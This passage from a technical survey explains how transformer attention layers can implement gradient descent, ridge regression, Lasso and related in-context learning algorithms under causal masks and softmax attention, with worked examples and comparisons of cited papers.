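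The gradient steps also work in a decoder, by the same argument as for linear attention above. The final layer needs a further change that isn't in the appendix. In the encoder, this layer averages the predictions for the query obtained from every token's weights. This works when the weights are identical, but a causal mask makes them differ. In the running case, the five tokens of the alternating format would end up with weights of 0, 2, 2, 1.2 and 1.2, which average 1.28 instead of 1.2. The layer therefore has to select the query's own weight, for example with the flag described earlier.

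According to the appendix, the constructions for two-layer networks also carry over. This is less obvious, because such a network's prediction depends on all its hidden units, so in general a single attention score can't compute the error on an example. If the example's own token computes the prediction first, the prediction uses that token's weights. Under a causal mask, these weights depend on fewer examples, so the problem of outdated errors returns.

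### Ridge regression at every position

Guo and colleagues prove a complete result for decoders, again with ReLU attention. Their Theorem B.5 gives a network that approximates the ridge regression prediction at every input in the alternating format. The network divides the attention scores by the position of the attending token.

The network needs only one layer to copy inputs to labels. At token $k$, the score for token $l$ is

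$$\max\big(k\,[1 - (k - l - 1)^2],\, 0\big) ,$$

which is $k$ for the token just before it and 0 for all others that it can read. Dividing by the position turns the $k$ into 1, and the head returns an exact copy.

The next layers take the gradient steps, with three heads each. After the copying, both tokens of an earlier pair contain its input $x$, but only the label's token contains $y$. Each layer uses the weight $w$ at the reading position to compute a score of $w^\top x / 2$ for the input's token and $w^\top x / 2 - y$ for the label's token. The two scores add up to the error, $w^\top x - y$.

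Two of the heads recover the sign of each score $z$ and exclude the current input at the same time, by computing

$$\max(z + M, 0) - \max(M, 0) .$$

This equals $z$ if $M$ is large and positive, and 0 if $M$ is large and negative. Guo and colleagues set $M = R\,(3g - 1)$, where $g$ is how many pairs back the token lies and $R$ again bounds the scores. For earlier pairs $M$ is at least $2R$, and for the current one it is $-R$. The third head attends only to its own token and subtracts a multiple of the weight, which is the gradient of the ridge penalty. (The key vector printed for this head doesn't quite give the intended score, but a small correction to its entries does.)

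At input number $j$, which has $j - 1$ examples before it, the layer takes an exact gradient step with a learning rate of $\eta\,(j-1)/(2j-1)$. The table shows the running case without a penalty. With $\eta = 0.5$, the learning rate is 0.167 at the second input and 0.2 at the query.

| | First input | Second input | Query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples available | none | (1, 2) | (1, 2) and (2, 2) |
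| Weight after one step | 0 | 0.33 | 0.6 |
| Weight after two steps | 0 | 0.61 | 0.9 |
| Limit | 0 | 2 | 1.2 |

A final layer with two heads multiplies each input by the weight in its own token, which avoids the averaging problem in the encoder's read-out. No position uses another position's weight at any stage.

The total depth is $\lceil 3\kappa \ln(B_x B_w / 2\varepsilon) \rceil + 2$. The factor of 3, up from 2 in the encoder, allows for the smaller learning rate at early positions. For the same condition number of 5 and thousandfold reduction as before, this gives 106 layers, compared with 71 for the encoder.

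The larger difference is in $\kappa$, which here is $1 + B_x^2/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the ridge penalty. Early in the prompt there are fewer examples than dimensions, so the data provide no curvature in some directions, and the proof relies on the penalty for it. With a small penalty, the guarantee therefore requires a very deep network. In the running case, $B_x = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$ give $\kappa = 9$ and a depth of 189 for a thousandfold reduction. The ridge solution at the query is then 1, compared with 1.2 for least squares. Reducing $\lambda$ to 0.05 brings the solution to 1.18 but raises the guaranteed depth to 1,681.

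This trade-off affects the guarantee more than the algorithm. Without a penalty, the same layer takes full-batch steps on the empirical risk. Once the prompt contains enough varied examples, the query's weight converges at a rate set by the curvature of the data.

A fixed penalty also can't be optimal at every position. Guo and colleagues add it to the average loss, so its influence doesn't fade as examples accumulate. If the running pair repeats ten times, the solution for $\lambda = 0.5$ is still 1. For noisy linear data with a random true weight, Bai and colleagues give the optimal penalty as $d\sigma^2/N$, which shrinks as the prompt grows. A network with a single $\lambda$ in its weights can match that penalty at only one prompt length.

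The method extends to labels that depend on the input through a fixed neural network followed by a linear function that changes from prompt to prompt. In Theorem 1 of the same paper, the first layers compute the fixed network's features at each input, and the later layers run the ridge regression on those features.

### Causal kernel descent

For their sequences with $x_{t+1} = f(x_t)$, Sander and Peyré use a network that stores no weight. Position $t$ holds a prediction $u_t$ of the next token, and each layer updates it by

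$$u_t \leftarrow u_t - \eta \Big( k(x_t, x_t)\, u_t + \sum_{s < t} k(x_t, x_s)\, (u_s - x_{s+1}) \Big) .$$

Here $k$ is a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two vectors. With linear attention, $k$ is their inner product, and with unnormalised exponential attention, it is the exponential of that product. One head attends to earlier tokens whose predecessors resemble $x_t$ and returns those tokens. The other attends to earlier tokens that resemble $x_t$ and returns their current predictions.

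The errors $u_s - x_{s+1}$ come from the earlier positions' own predictions, so this is a residual-updating construction, and its limit is generally not the least squares solution. Sander and Peyré derive it from gradient descent on the least squares problem by dropping every term that would require a later token.

The limit of causal kernel descent can differ substantially from the least-squares prediction. Let $f$ rotate vectors in the plane by 60 degrees, and start from $x_1 = (1, 0)$. After three tokens the model has two transitions, from $x_1$ to $x_2$ and from $x_2$ to $x_3$. These determine the rotation, so least squares predicts the fourth token, $(-1, 0)$, exactly. Causal kernel descent with the inner product as its kernel converges to about $(-0.63, -0.22)$, an error of 0.43. Each further token halves the error, so the method does find the rotation over a longer sequence.

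In exchange, causal kernel descent stores much less. A linear rule for vectors with $d$ entries is a $d \times d$ matrix, so a weight-carrying network would need $d^2$ entries per token for the weight, and at least one error score for each output coordinate. Causal kernel descent instead stores the prediction $u_t$, which has only $d$ entries. With the exponential kernel, the implied weight is infinite-dimensional, so no token could hold it. The network can still compute the predictions because they depend on the weight only through the similarities between tokens.

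Real text consists of discrete tokens from a fixed vocabulary, not arbitrary vectors. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) gives a three-layer transformer for this case that estimates how much each earlier token matters for the next one. The transformer performs exactly one step of mirror descent, a generalisation of gradient descent that can keep a set of weights positive and summing to one.

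### Prompt format, normalisation and width

| | Bai and colleagues | Guo and colleagues | Sander and Peyré |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | full attention | causal | causal |
| Prompt | joint format | alternating format | sequence in which each token labels the one before |
| Attention | ReLU | ReLU | linear, exponential or softmax |
| Scores divided by | number of tokens | position of the reading token | nothing, or their sum with softmax |
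| Each token stores | the same weight | its own weight | its own prediction |
| Entries per token | at least $2d + 3$ | at least $2d + 10$ | $4d + 2$ |
| Limit with depth | minimum over all examples | ridge solution at every input | Kaczmarz-type solution |

The choice of divisor affects whether a network works on prompts of different lengths. The encoder divides by $N + 1$, because the query counts as a token, and corrects for this with a factor of $(N+1)/N$ in its value matrices, which therefore depend slightly on the number of examples. A network built for two examples would take steps about 1.46 times too large on a prompt with 40. With plain linear attention and a fixed $\eta/n$, the steps would be 20 times too large. The matrices in Guo and colleagues' decoder don't depend on the prompt's length, and the learning rate at every position stays between a third and a half of $\eta$.

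That decoder needs position codes to do this. Each token stores its position and its position's square and cube, because the copying scores are cubic in the position. At token 80, the label of the fortieth example, the cube is 512,000, and the layer adds and subtracts terms of up to about a million to get a score of 80. This works in exact arithmetic, but the 16-bit formats that language models commonly use would lose the result to rounding or overflow.

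The extra width is small by comparison. For inputs with 20 entries, the encoder needs at least 43 entries per token and the decoder at least 50, and neither minimum grows with the number of examples. When labels are single numbers, running the regression under a causal mask therefore takes a few more entries per token and one extra layer for copying. The number of steps still depends on the data's condition number.

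## What changes when the attention uses softmax?

The exact gradient steps in the previous section rely on linear or ReLU attention, whereas language models use softmax. Take the weight-carrying layer again, in which the score of example $i$ is its error, $r_i = w^\top x_i - y_i$. A softmax head with these scores returns

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i x_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{k} e^{r_k}} .$$

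The weights $a_i$ are always positive, so a prediction that is too low moves $w$ in the same direction as one that is too high. The weights also sum to one, and adding the same number to every score leaves them unchanged. In the running case, with examples $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 2)$, both errors are −2 at $w = 0$, so each example gets a weight of 1/2 and the head returns the mean input, 1.5. It would also return 1.5 if both errors were −20, or if both were zero and the gradient vanished.

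### Subtracting one head from another

As with ReLU attention, a second head can supply the missing signs. Let one head use the scores $\tau r_i$ and the other $-\tau r_i$, where $\tau$ is a small positive number. Since $e^z \approx 1 + z$ for small $z$, the weights are

$$a_i^{\pm} \approx \frac{1}{n}\big(1 \pm \tau\,(r_i - \bar r)\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean error. Subtracting the second head from the first leaves

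$$a_i^{+} - a_i^{-} \approx \frac{2\tau}{n}\,(r_i - \bar r) .$$

This can have either sign, and it grows in proportion to the errors. If the value matrices divide by $2\tau$, the two heads together return

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (r_i - \bar r)\, x_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i x_i - \bar r\, \bar x ,$$

which is the mean gradient minus the product of the mean error and the mean input $\bar x$.

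In the running example, this correction cancels the whole gradient. At $w = 0$ the errors are equal, so both heads return 1.5 and their difference is zero for any $\tau$. The mean gradient is −3, but the network leaves $w$ at 0 instead of moving it toward the least squares weight of 1.2.

The centred sum is the gradient for a different problem, linear regression with an intercept. If the model predicts $wx + b$ and $b$ always takes its best value for the current $w$, the gradient with respect to $w$ is the centred sum. Both labels in the running case are 2, so a line with slope 0 and intercept 2 fits them perfectly. But the network outputs only $w x_q$, without the intercept, so it predicts 0. Adding an input entry that is always 1, the usual way to include an intercept, doesn't help, because the centred gradient for that entry is the mean of $r_i - \bar r$, which is always zero.

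### A token that absorbs the attention

Softmax ignores a constant only if it is added to every score. An extra token with a fixed score, often called an anchor, therefore removes the centring. Give the anchor a score of 0 and a value of zero, and subtract a constant $A$ from the score of every example. If $p$ is the share of attention that the examples receive in total, the difference between the heads becomes

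$$a_i^{+} - a_i^{-} \approx \frac{2\tau p}{n}\,(r_i - p\,\bar r) .$$

Without an anchor, $p = 1$ and the heads subtract the full mean error. With an anchor and $A = 0$, two examples together receive two thirds of the attention, so the heads subtract two thirds of the mean error. As $A$ grows, $p$ falls towards zero and the centring disappears. The useful part of the signal shrinks too, but the value matrices can restore it by multiplying by $e^A$.

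The table gives the weights in the running case at $w = 0$, with $\tau = 0.1$ and $A = 5$ where there is an anchor.

| | Weight on (1, 2) | Weight on (2, 2) | Weight on anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive head, no anchor | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| Negative head, no anchor | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| Positive head, anchor | 0.00546 | 0.00546 | 0.989 |
| Negative head, anchor | 0.00810 | 0.00810 | 0.984 |

With the anchor, the heads differ by −0.00264 on each example. Multiplying by $e^5/(2\tau) \approx 742$ gives −1.96, close to the true error of −2. For $\eta = 0.2$, the layer moves the weight to 0.588, while an exact step gives 0.6. Raising $A$ to 10 gives 0.604, and reducing $\tau$ to 0.01 as well gives 0.600.

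In exact arithmetic the error can be as small as desired. In practice, a very small $\tau$ amplifies rounding error, because the layer subtracts two nearly equal weights and divides the difference by $2\tau$. In a 16-bit format that stores numbers to within about 0.4%, rounding one weight at $\tau = 0.01$ can change the computed error by about 0.2.

### Lasso in a causal softmax decoder

*Transformers with Signatures* (Cheng, Guo and Hambly, 2026) uses two heads and an anchor to build a causally masked decoder with softmax attention that solves the Lasso problem from the previous section. Earlier constructions for in-context Lasso used full attention or replaced the softmax.

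The inputs are paths, such as the movement of a price over time. A fixed calculation turns each path into its signature, a list of integrals that describe its shape. Linear combinations of these integrals can approximate any continuous function of the path, so the transformer only has to solve a linear regression on the signature features. The anchor is essential here because the list begins with a constant 1, whose weight a centred gradient could not change.

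The prompt consists of the anchor, the examples in the joint format, and the query, whose token also stores the weight $w$. In Lemma B.1 of the paper, the query's token assigns these scores:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{anchor:}\quad & 0 \\
\text{example } i\text{:}\quad & -A \pm \tau r_i \\
\text{query itself:}\quad & -2A \pm \tau\, w^\top x_q
\end{aligned}
$$

The upper sign belongs to the positive head. The extra $-A$ in the last row keeps the query from acting as an example.

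The causal mask doesn't break the construction, because the example tokens never change. They store no weight, so their query vectors are zero and both heads attend evenly to the positions the mask allows. The two heads have opposite values, so their outputs cancel exactly. At the query token, the lemma bounds the distance from an exact gradient step by a constant times $\tau^2 + e^{-A}/\tau$. Choosing $\tau$ small enough and then $A$ large enough makes this bound as small as desired.

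After each gradient step, the MLP shrinks the weights as in Bai and colleagues' Lasso construction and also clips them to the range from $-R$ to $R$. It does both exactly, with $4P + 1$ hidden units for $P$ features. A final layer computes the prediction $z = w^\top x_q$, again with two heads. The query's token attends to itself with a score of $\pm\tau z$ and to the anchor with a score of 0, and the examples get almost no weight. The difference between the heads, times $2/\tau$, is close to

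$$\frac{2}{\tau}\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\tau z}{2}\Big) .$$

For $z = 1.2$ and $\tau = 0.1$ this is 1.199.

The guaranteed depth is large. If no feature vector is longer than $K$ and no label exceeds $K$ in size, the proof uses a learning rate of $1/(1 + K^2)$ and

$$\Big\lceil \frac{(1 + K^2)\, R^2 P}{\gamma} \Big\rceil + 1$$

layers to bring the Lasso objective within $\gamma$ of its minimum. In the running case, $K = 2$ gives the familiar learning rate of 0.2. With $R = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, the formula asks for 2,001 layers, although with a penalty of 0.1 four steps are enough. The rate of $1/\gamma$ is the same as in Bai and colleagues' ReLU construction for the Lasso.

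In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues trained a causal transformer with 12 layers and eight heads on labels that depended on 16 of 155 signature features. They used the F1 score to measure how well it identified those 16 features. A score of 1 means it identified exactly the right set.

| Examples in the prompt | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.403 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
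| Transformer | 0.404 | 0.725 | 0.988 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The transformer was trained on at most 128 examples per prompt, so it does extrapolate to longer prompts. But at 64 examples it does much worse than the Lasso, even though its training loss directly penalised errors in the estimated weights. The paper concludes that the model can effectively simulate in-context Lasso, but the scores show only that the two methods find the same features when there are plenty of examples.

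The two clearly differ on another task, in which a two-layer transformer had to predict the cost of executing a trade under a hidden rule for how trading moves the price. From a single example, the transformer explained 93% of the variance in costs, while the Lasso on the same features explained 18%. With 16 examples, the figures were 99% and 91%. A procedure fitted only to the prompt could hardly do so well from one example, and Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference partly to what the network learned from its training tasks.

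### Debiased gradient descent in trained models

Training can also produce a pair of opposite heads without an anchor. In *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, He, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained one-layer softmax models from random weights on linear regression with squared loss. A causal mask let each position read only earlier ones. In a typical case, the model had two heads, and the prompts had 40 examples in five dimensions.

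In the trained models, each head's scores are close to a multiple of $x_i^\top x_q$. The multiple has nearly the same size $\omega$ in every head, but it is positive in some and negative in others. Each head returns a weighted average of the labels, multiplied by a number with the same sign as its scores, and these numbers sum to about zero. For two heads with multipliers $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and small scores, the expansion from above gives the prediction

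$$\hat y_q \approx \frac{2\mu\omega}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - \bar y)\, x_i^\top x_q .$$

This is one full-batch step from zero after subtracting the mean label $\bar y$. He and colleagues call the procedure debiased gradient descent.

The same expansion explains why a second head helps. A single head returns

$$\mu\Big(\bar y + \frac{\omega}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - \bar y)\, x_i^\top x_q\Big) ,$$

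and the mean label carries no information about the query. A small $\omega$ keeps the approximation accurate but requires a large $\mu$, which magnifies $\bar y$ as well. The negative head cancels it. He and colleagues prove that models with at least two heads have a strictly lower error than those with one, and that the learned predictor is nearly optimal up to a constant factor.

Centring makes little difference on their data because inputs and labels have a mean of zero. The product $\bar y\,\bar x$ then shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, faster than the sampling noise in the gradient. On the running pair, the same network would predict 0 for every query, because both labels are 2 and any weighted average of them is also 2.

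When some directions of the input vary more than others, the heads learn a preconditioned version of the step. He et al. also trained models to solve several regression tasks at once. When there are more heads than tasks, different heads specialise in different tasks. When there are more tasks than heads, but fewer than twice as many, single heads encode several tasks.

### Gradient descent with a kernel

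The positive weights of softmax attention can be an advantage for classification. *Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) studies one gradient descent step on the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for predicting one of $C$ classes. It builds on 2023 work by Xiang Cheng, Yuxin Chen and Suvrit Sra on transformers that perform gradient descent on functions.

The classifier first maps each input to a feature vector $\varphi(x)$, then multiplies it by a weight matrix to get one score per class, and a final softmax turns these scores into probabilities. With all weights at zero, every class has probability $1/C$. Let $y_i$ be the label as a vector with a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. After one full-batch step, the class scores for the query are

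$$\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big(y_i - \frac{1}{C}\mathbf{1}\Big)\, k(x_i, x_q) , \qquad k(x, x') = \varphi(x)^\top \varphi(x') .$$

The term with $1/C$ adds the same amount to every class, so it cancels in the final softmax. The rest is a sum of labels weighted by $k(x_i, x_q)$. If the kernel $k$ is never negative, positive attention weights are enough to compute this sum.

The construction uses the Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\lVert x - x'\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$. For inputs of length one, it equals $e^{x^\top x'/\sigma^2}$ times a constant, which is the numerator of a softmax weight with the score $x^\top x'/\sigma^2$. The denominator acts as a learning rate that depends on the prompt:

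$$\eta(X) = \frac{c\, n\, e^{1/\sigma^2}}{\sum_{i} e^{x_i^\top x_q/\sigma^2}} ,$$

with $c$ a fixed number. One softmax head therefore takes one such step exactly. The authors define their attention without a mask, but add that a causal mask makes no difference to their single layer.

The learning rate falls when many examples lie close to the query, so it varies between queries in the same prompt. A classifier trained once on the examples would have the same learning rate for every query. For any given query, the learning rate multiplies all class scores by the same positive number, so it changes the model's confidence but not the class it predicts.

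The kernel's width $\sigma$ can change that choice. Suppose the query coincides with an example of class 1, and two examples of class 2 lie 45 degrees away. Linear attention gives class 1 a total of 1 and class 2 a total of about 1.41, so class 2 wins. With $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, softmax attention puts 90% of the weight on class 1. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, it puts only 40% there, and class 2 wins again.

Dragutinović and colleagues trained a softmax layer on prompts with 100 examples, five classes and five input dimensions. They compared it with the constructed step, after choosing $c$ and $\sigma$ by grid search. Across 512 prompts, the two had almost equal loss and almost equal confidence in the correct class. Two ablations agree with the roles of the learning rate and the width:

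- Ordinary kernel descent with the best width and a constant learning rate was about as accurate as the trained layer, but had a higher loss.
- A trained layer with its width fixed at $\sigma^2 = 1$ gained little from the adaptive learning rate.

In some training runs, the layer instead learned to attend to the examples furthest from the query and lower the scores of their classes. The construction doesn't describe those runs, because it requires both $c$ and the multiplier on the attention scores to be positive. Even for the other runs, the agreement is little evidence for gradient descent in particular, because the formula is also kernel smoothing applied to class scores, and one step from zero can't distinguish the two methods.

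### Normalised gradient descent

With another loss, a single softmax head can take any number of exact steps. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, classify inputs with labels of 1 or −1. Write $z_i = y_i x_i$, so that $w^\top z_i$ is positive when the prediction has the right sign. They use the exponential loss,

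$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-w^\top z_i} ,$$

as a convenient relative of the logistic loss. Dividing the negative gradient by the loss gives

$$-\frac{\nabla L(w)}{L(w)} = \frac{\sum_i e^{-w^\top z_i}\, z_i}{\sum_k e^{-w^\top z_k}} .$$

The right-hand side is the output of a softmax head with scores $-w^\top z_i$ and values $z_i$. Each example moves the weight towards its own $z_i$, so the gradient needs no negative coefficients, and the softmax denominator provides the normalisation. In Theorem 4.1 of the paper, $L$ layers with one head each and no MLP take $L$ such steps exactly. For logistic regression, Bai and colleagues needed many ReLU heads per layer to approximate an ordinary gradient step.

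Normalisation matters because the gradient of this loss fades as the classifier improves. Suppose the two values of $z_i$ are 1 and 2:

| Weight | Negative gradient | Divided by the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.086 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 0.0034 | 1.01 |

If some boundary separates the classes, both methods turn $w$ towards the maximum-margin direction, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest example. After $L$ normalised steps, the error in direction is at most of order $\log n / L$. For ordinary gradient descent, Zhang and Cao cite a rate of $\log\log L/\log L$. At that rate, reaching the same accuracy would require exponentially many layers.

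The mask in the paper only prevents tokens from attending to the query, so the examples can attend to one another in both directions. The theorem leaves two blocks of the key–query matrix arbitrary. If both are zero, the construction works just as well when each example attends only to earlier ones, because the query then uses only the original $z_i$.

An ordinary causal mask would also let the query attend to itself, with a score of 0 and a value of zero. This would add 1 to the denominator, just as an anchor does. At a weight of 5 in the table, the update would fall from 1.01 to 0.007. As the loss shrinks, the extra 1 would dominate the sum and the network would return to ordinary gradient steps. So a token that absorbs attention removes the advantage here, although it makes gradient descent on squared loss possible.

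Zhang and Cao also show that training can find these weights. They train one layer to imitate a single ordinary gradient step with learning rate $\alpha$, starting from a random weight of length one. The inputs are normal with variance $\sigma^2$ in each direction. If the number of examples is at least of order $d^2$, gradient descent reduces the layer to two numbers, which converge to about $\alpha e^{\sigma^2/2}$ for the step size and 1 for the scores. The trained layer takes normalised steps, even though the step it was trained to imitate is not normalised.

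They interpret this as evidence that transformers may discover algorithms that differ from their supervision. A simpler reading is that the learned algorithm barely differs from the teacher's on the training data. In high dimensions, a random starting weight has a loss close to $e^{\sigma^2/2}$ on nearly every prompt, so multiplying the teacher's step by that constant and dividing by the loss hardly changes it. The two algorithms diverge once the layer runs repeatedly and the loss falls.

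In the experiments, single layers trained in three settings, from 60 examples in 20 dimensions to 150 examples in 30 dimensions, ended training close to the predicted values. The layers closely tracked normalised gradient descent and outperformed ordinary gradient descent when applied repeatedly to prompts with 500 examples from normal, Laplace and uniform distributions.

### One head and a very long prompt

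On squared loss, a single softmax head can approximate a gradient step if the prompt is long and the data have a mean of zero. Suppose the inputs are standard normal numbers, each label is three times its input, and the query is 0.5. Weighting each input $x$ by $e^{0.5x}$ shifts the centre of the input distribution from 0 to 0.5, so the weighted average label is 1.5, the correct answer. The weights are all positive, but the labels have both signs, and the weighting favours labels whose inputs have the same sign as the query.

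*Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (Xu and Fang, 2026) proves a general version for a causal softmax head whose queries and keys contain the inputs and whose values contain the labels. As the prompt grows, the output converges to a positive multiple of $\Sigma_{yx}\, x_q$, where $\Sigma_{yx}$ is the covariance between labels and inputs. This limit is one gradient descent step from zero on the expected squared loss, rather than on the average loss over the prompt. For a prompt of finite length $n$, the output only approximates this step, and the mean squared error of the attention average shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

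The theorem covers zero-mean normal distributions and others with the same elliptical symmetry. For normal data with a non-zero mean, the head also returns the mean label, which He and colleagues' negative head removes. The error bound also requires the attention scores to have a variance of at most 1. For standard normal inputs in 16 dimensions, dividing the scores by $\sqrt{16} = 4$, as is usual, keeps the variance near 1 for a typical query. Without this scaling, the variance would be about 16, and a few examples would receive almost all the weight. The effective number of examples falls by a factor of $e$ raised to the variance, which is about 2.7 with scaling and about nine million without it.

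Xu and Fang then stack these heads into a residual-updating network, in which each position updates its own error. Under a causal mask, early positions can attend to only a few examples, so their estimates are poor. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that the long-prompt approximation holds equally well at every position.

That assumption doesn't contradict Ding and colleagues' result that a masked network converges to the wrong weight. They fix the prompt and add layers, and the stale errors from early positions then determine the limit. Xu and Fang fix the number of layers and lengthen the prompt, so early positions become a negligible share of the average. The softmax also divides by the number of positions each token can read, which gives every position the same learning rate.

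To test the stack, they ran eight constructed layers on noiseless regression with 16 inputs and four outputs, averaging over 256 random tasks. The output approached the result of eight steps of gradient descent on the expected loss as the prompt grew to a few hundred examples. But with a learning rate of 0.01 and input variances between 0.25 and 1, eight steps cover only 2% to 8% of the distance to the correct weights. Eight such steps point in almost the same direction as one, so the reported cosine similarity near 1 doesn't distinguish between them. The shrinking squared error does show that the output has the right size.

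### Does softmax adapt to the length of the prompt?

| | Mask | Loss | Heads per layer | Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | causal | squared, with Lasso penalty | 2 | many | approximate, any tolerance |
| He and colleagues | causal, without self-attention | squared | 2 or more | 1 | approximate |
| Dragutinović and colleagues | irrelevant | cross-entropy | 1 | 1 | exact for inputs of length one |
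| Zhang and Cao | query hidden | exponential | 1 | many | exact |
| Xu and Fang | causal | expected squared | 1 | 1, or more under an assumption | exact only in the limit |

A softmax head returns an average however many examples the prompt contains. He and colleagues found that their trained softmax models worked on prompts longer than those in training. Repeating the examples ten times leaves the averages unchanged in every construction in the table except Cheng and colleagues'.

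In this construction, the anchor takes nearly all the attention, so the denominator stays close to 1 and the heads add up the examples instead of averaging them. The value matrices therefore contain a factor of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of examples. This factor is fixed, so a longer prompt makes the steps too large, as with linear attention. Raising the anchor's score from 0 to $\log n$ would restore the average, but the query's token would have to encode $n$, for instance through a position code.

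## How do depth, looping and written-out estimates supply further steps?

In the attention constructions described so far, each further gradient step takes at least one more pass through an attention layer. A network can get more passes by having more layers or by running the same layer repeatedly. It can also append its current estimate of the weight to the sequence and then process the longer sequence. Theorists use this last design as a simple model of chain of thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate results before its answer.

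| | New layers | Loop | Written estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters for $k$ steps | grow with $k$ | fixed | fixed |
| Number of steps | fixed by the design | can change at run time | can change at run time |
| Earlier estimates | lost | lost | stay in the sequence |
| Extra tokens | none | none | one per step |

### Running one layer in a loop

The residual-updating and weight-carrying constructions both use the same matrices for every step, so either can run as a loop. Looping saves parameters but doesn't avoid the effects of the causal mask, because it leads to the same limits as stacking layers.

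Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, ask whether training produces such a loop. They use a linear attention layer with a residual update and a mask that hides only the query, so the examples can all attend to one another. They fix most of the weights and train a matrix $A$, which sits between the two inputs in the attention score, and a vector $u$, which mixes the inputs into the labels when it is nonzero. If $u = 0$, running the layer $L$ times gives $L$ steps of gradient descent preconditioned by $A$.

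For normally distributed inputs, they prove that the lowest-loss weights have $u = 0$ and $A$ close to the inverse of the inputs' covariance. They also prove that gradient flow, which is training with infinitely small steps, comes close to this solution when the covariance is the identity and $u$ is held at zero. Once $u$ is zero, any $A$ gives some version of preconditioned gradient descent, so these results are more about which preconditioner training finds than which algorithm it finds.

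The theorem on the best weights requires prompts with $n \ge 64\,L^2 d^4\, 16^L$ examples, which is about 655 million for 10 dimensions and two loops. At that length it guarantees a loss of at most 1, whereas one well-chosen gradient step already reaches about 0.0000002. Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, point out this weakness and prove a sharper bound, under which two or more loops do beat a single step on long prompts. *Bypassing the Exponential Dependency* (2024) shows that when the examples are well conditioned, a looped linear transformer does not need exponentially many of them and can reduce the error by a factor of $e^{-T/2\kappa}$ in $T$ loops, where $\kappa$ is the condition number. For a thousandfold reduction with $\kappa = 5$, the bound gives 70 loops, the same as Bai and colleagues' bound for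 stacked layers.

In practice, training works with far fewer examples per prompt than the theorem requires. Gatmiry and colleagues found that $A$ was very close to the identity even when a prompt had fewer examples than dimensions. One layer looped $L$ times reached about the same loss as $L$ separate layers. Models trained with two or five loops kept improving when run for more loops, including on inputs with a different covariance. The theory predicts this as long as the new inputs have less than twice the training variance in every direction. In a direction above that limit, each loop overshoots so far that the error grows.

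Zhang and Cao trained looped softmax-attention models with 5, 10 and 20 passes from scratch, and the weights took on the structure that normalised gradient descent requires. No comparable theorem covers that training. *Looped Transformers* (2026), a survey, notes that existing guarantees hold only for particular linear-attention models, data distributions and training set-ups.

### Writing the estimate after the examples

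Huang and colleagues put the weight in a token of its own, placed after the examples. In the running case, with examples $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 2)$ and $\eta = 0.2$, the sequence after three steps is

$$
\begin{pmatrix}
1 & 2 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\
2 & 2 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\
0 & 0 & 0 & 0.6 & 0.9 & 1.05 \\
0 & 0 & 1 & 1 & 1 & 1
\end{pmatrix} .
$$

The rows hold the input, the label, the weight and a marker. At the last token, a single linear attention layer takes a full-batch step as the weight-carrying layer does, and the network appends the result as the next token. Earlier estimates have zeros in their input and label rows, so they contribute nothing to the step.

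This arrangement suits a decoder because each new estimate comes after all the examples and can attend to them despite the causal mask. The examples' tokens never change, so they can't hold outdated errors. Huang and colleagues define their attention without a mask, but they use only the output at the last position, which a causal mask would not change.

They also prove how much the extra tokens are worth. Without them, the best that one layer of linear attention can do is a single gradient step with a learning rate of $n/(n + d + 1)$. For standard normal inputs and weights, half the expected squared error in the weight is then

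$$\frac{d}{2} \cdot \frac{d+1}{n+d+1} .$$

With 20 examples in 10 dimensions, this error is 1.77, compared with 5 for an estimate of zero. The same layer can make the error as small as desired by writing more estimates. If $n$ exceeds $d$ by a large enough logarithmic factor, a number of steps proportional to $\log d$ brings the error below any fixed power of $1/d$.

To train the model, Huang and colleagues ran gradient descent on each prompt and gave it the resulting sequence of estimates. It had to predict each next estimate from the correct earlier ones and, at the last position, the true weight. They prove that gradient flow converges to the construction when only the relevant blocks of the model's weights start non-zero. At test time the model continues from its own estimates, so its errors could build up, but a further theorem bounds their total. In experiments with 20 examples in 10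 dimensions, the model's weights converged to the constructed pattern, up to a scaling factor, even when all of them started at random values. The loss fell close to zero with 10 written estimates and kept falling as the number rose to 40.

The model in these experiments was shown gradient descent at every step of its training, so its success is little evidence of whether a transformer would learn the method without being shown it. The estimates are also vectors of real numbers, whereas a language model outputs words and digits from a fixed vocabulary. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) observes that with such continuous tokens, writing out estimates is equivalent to a form of looping. It also finds that using more iterations during training pushes the model towards a general gradient descent solver, which improves predictions on new kinds of data even when the training loss is already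 zero.

One difference from an ordinary loop is that earlier estimates remain available. Cai and Cao (2026), in *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training*, show what this makes possible. They begin with the same imitation of gradient descent, then train the model on its own estimates, with the true weight as the target at every step. The model learns to approximate the Heavy-Ball method,

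$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha_t\, \nabla L(w_t) + \beta_t\,(w_t - w_{t-1}) ,$$

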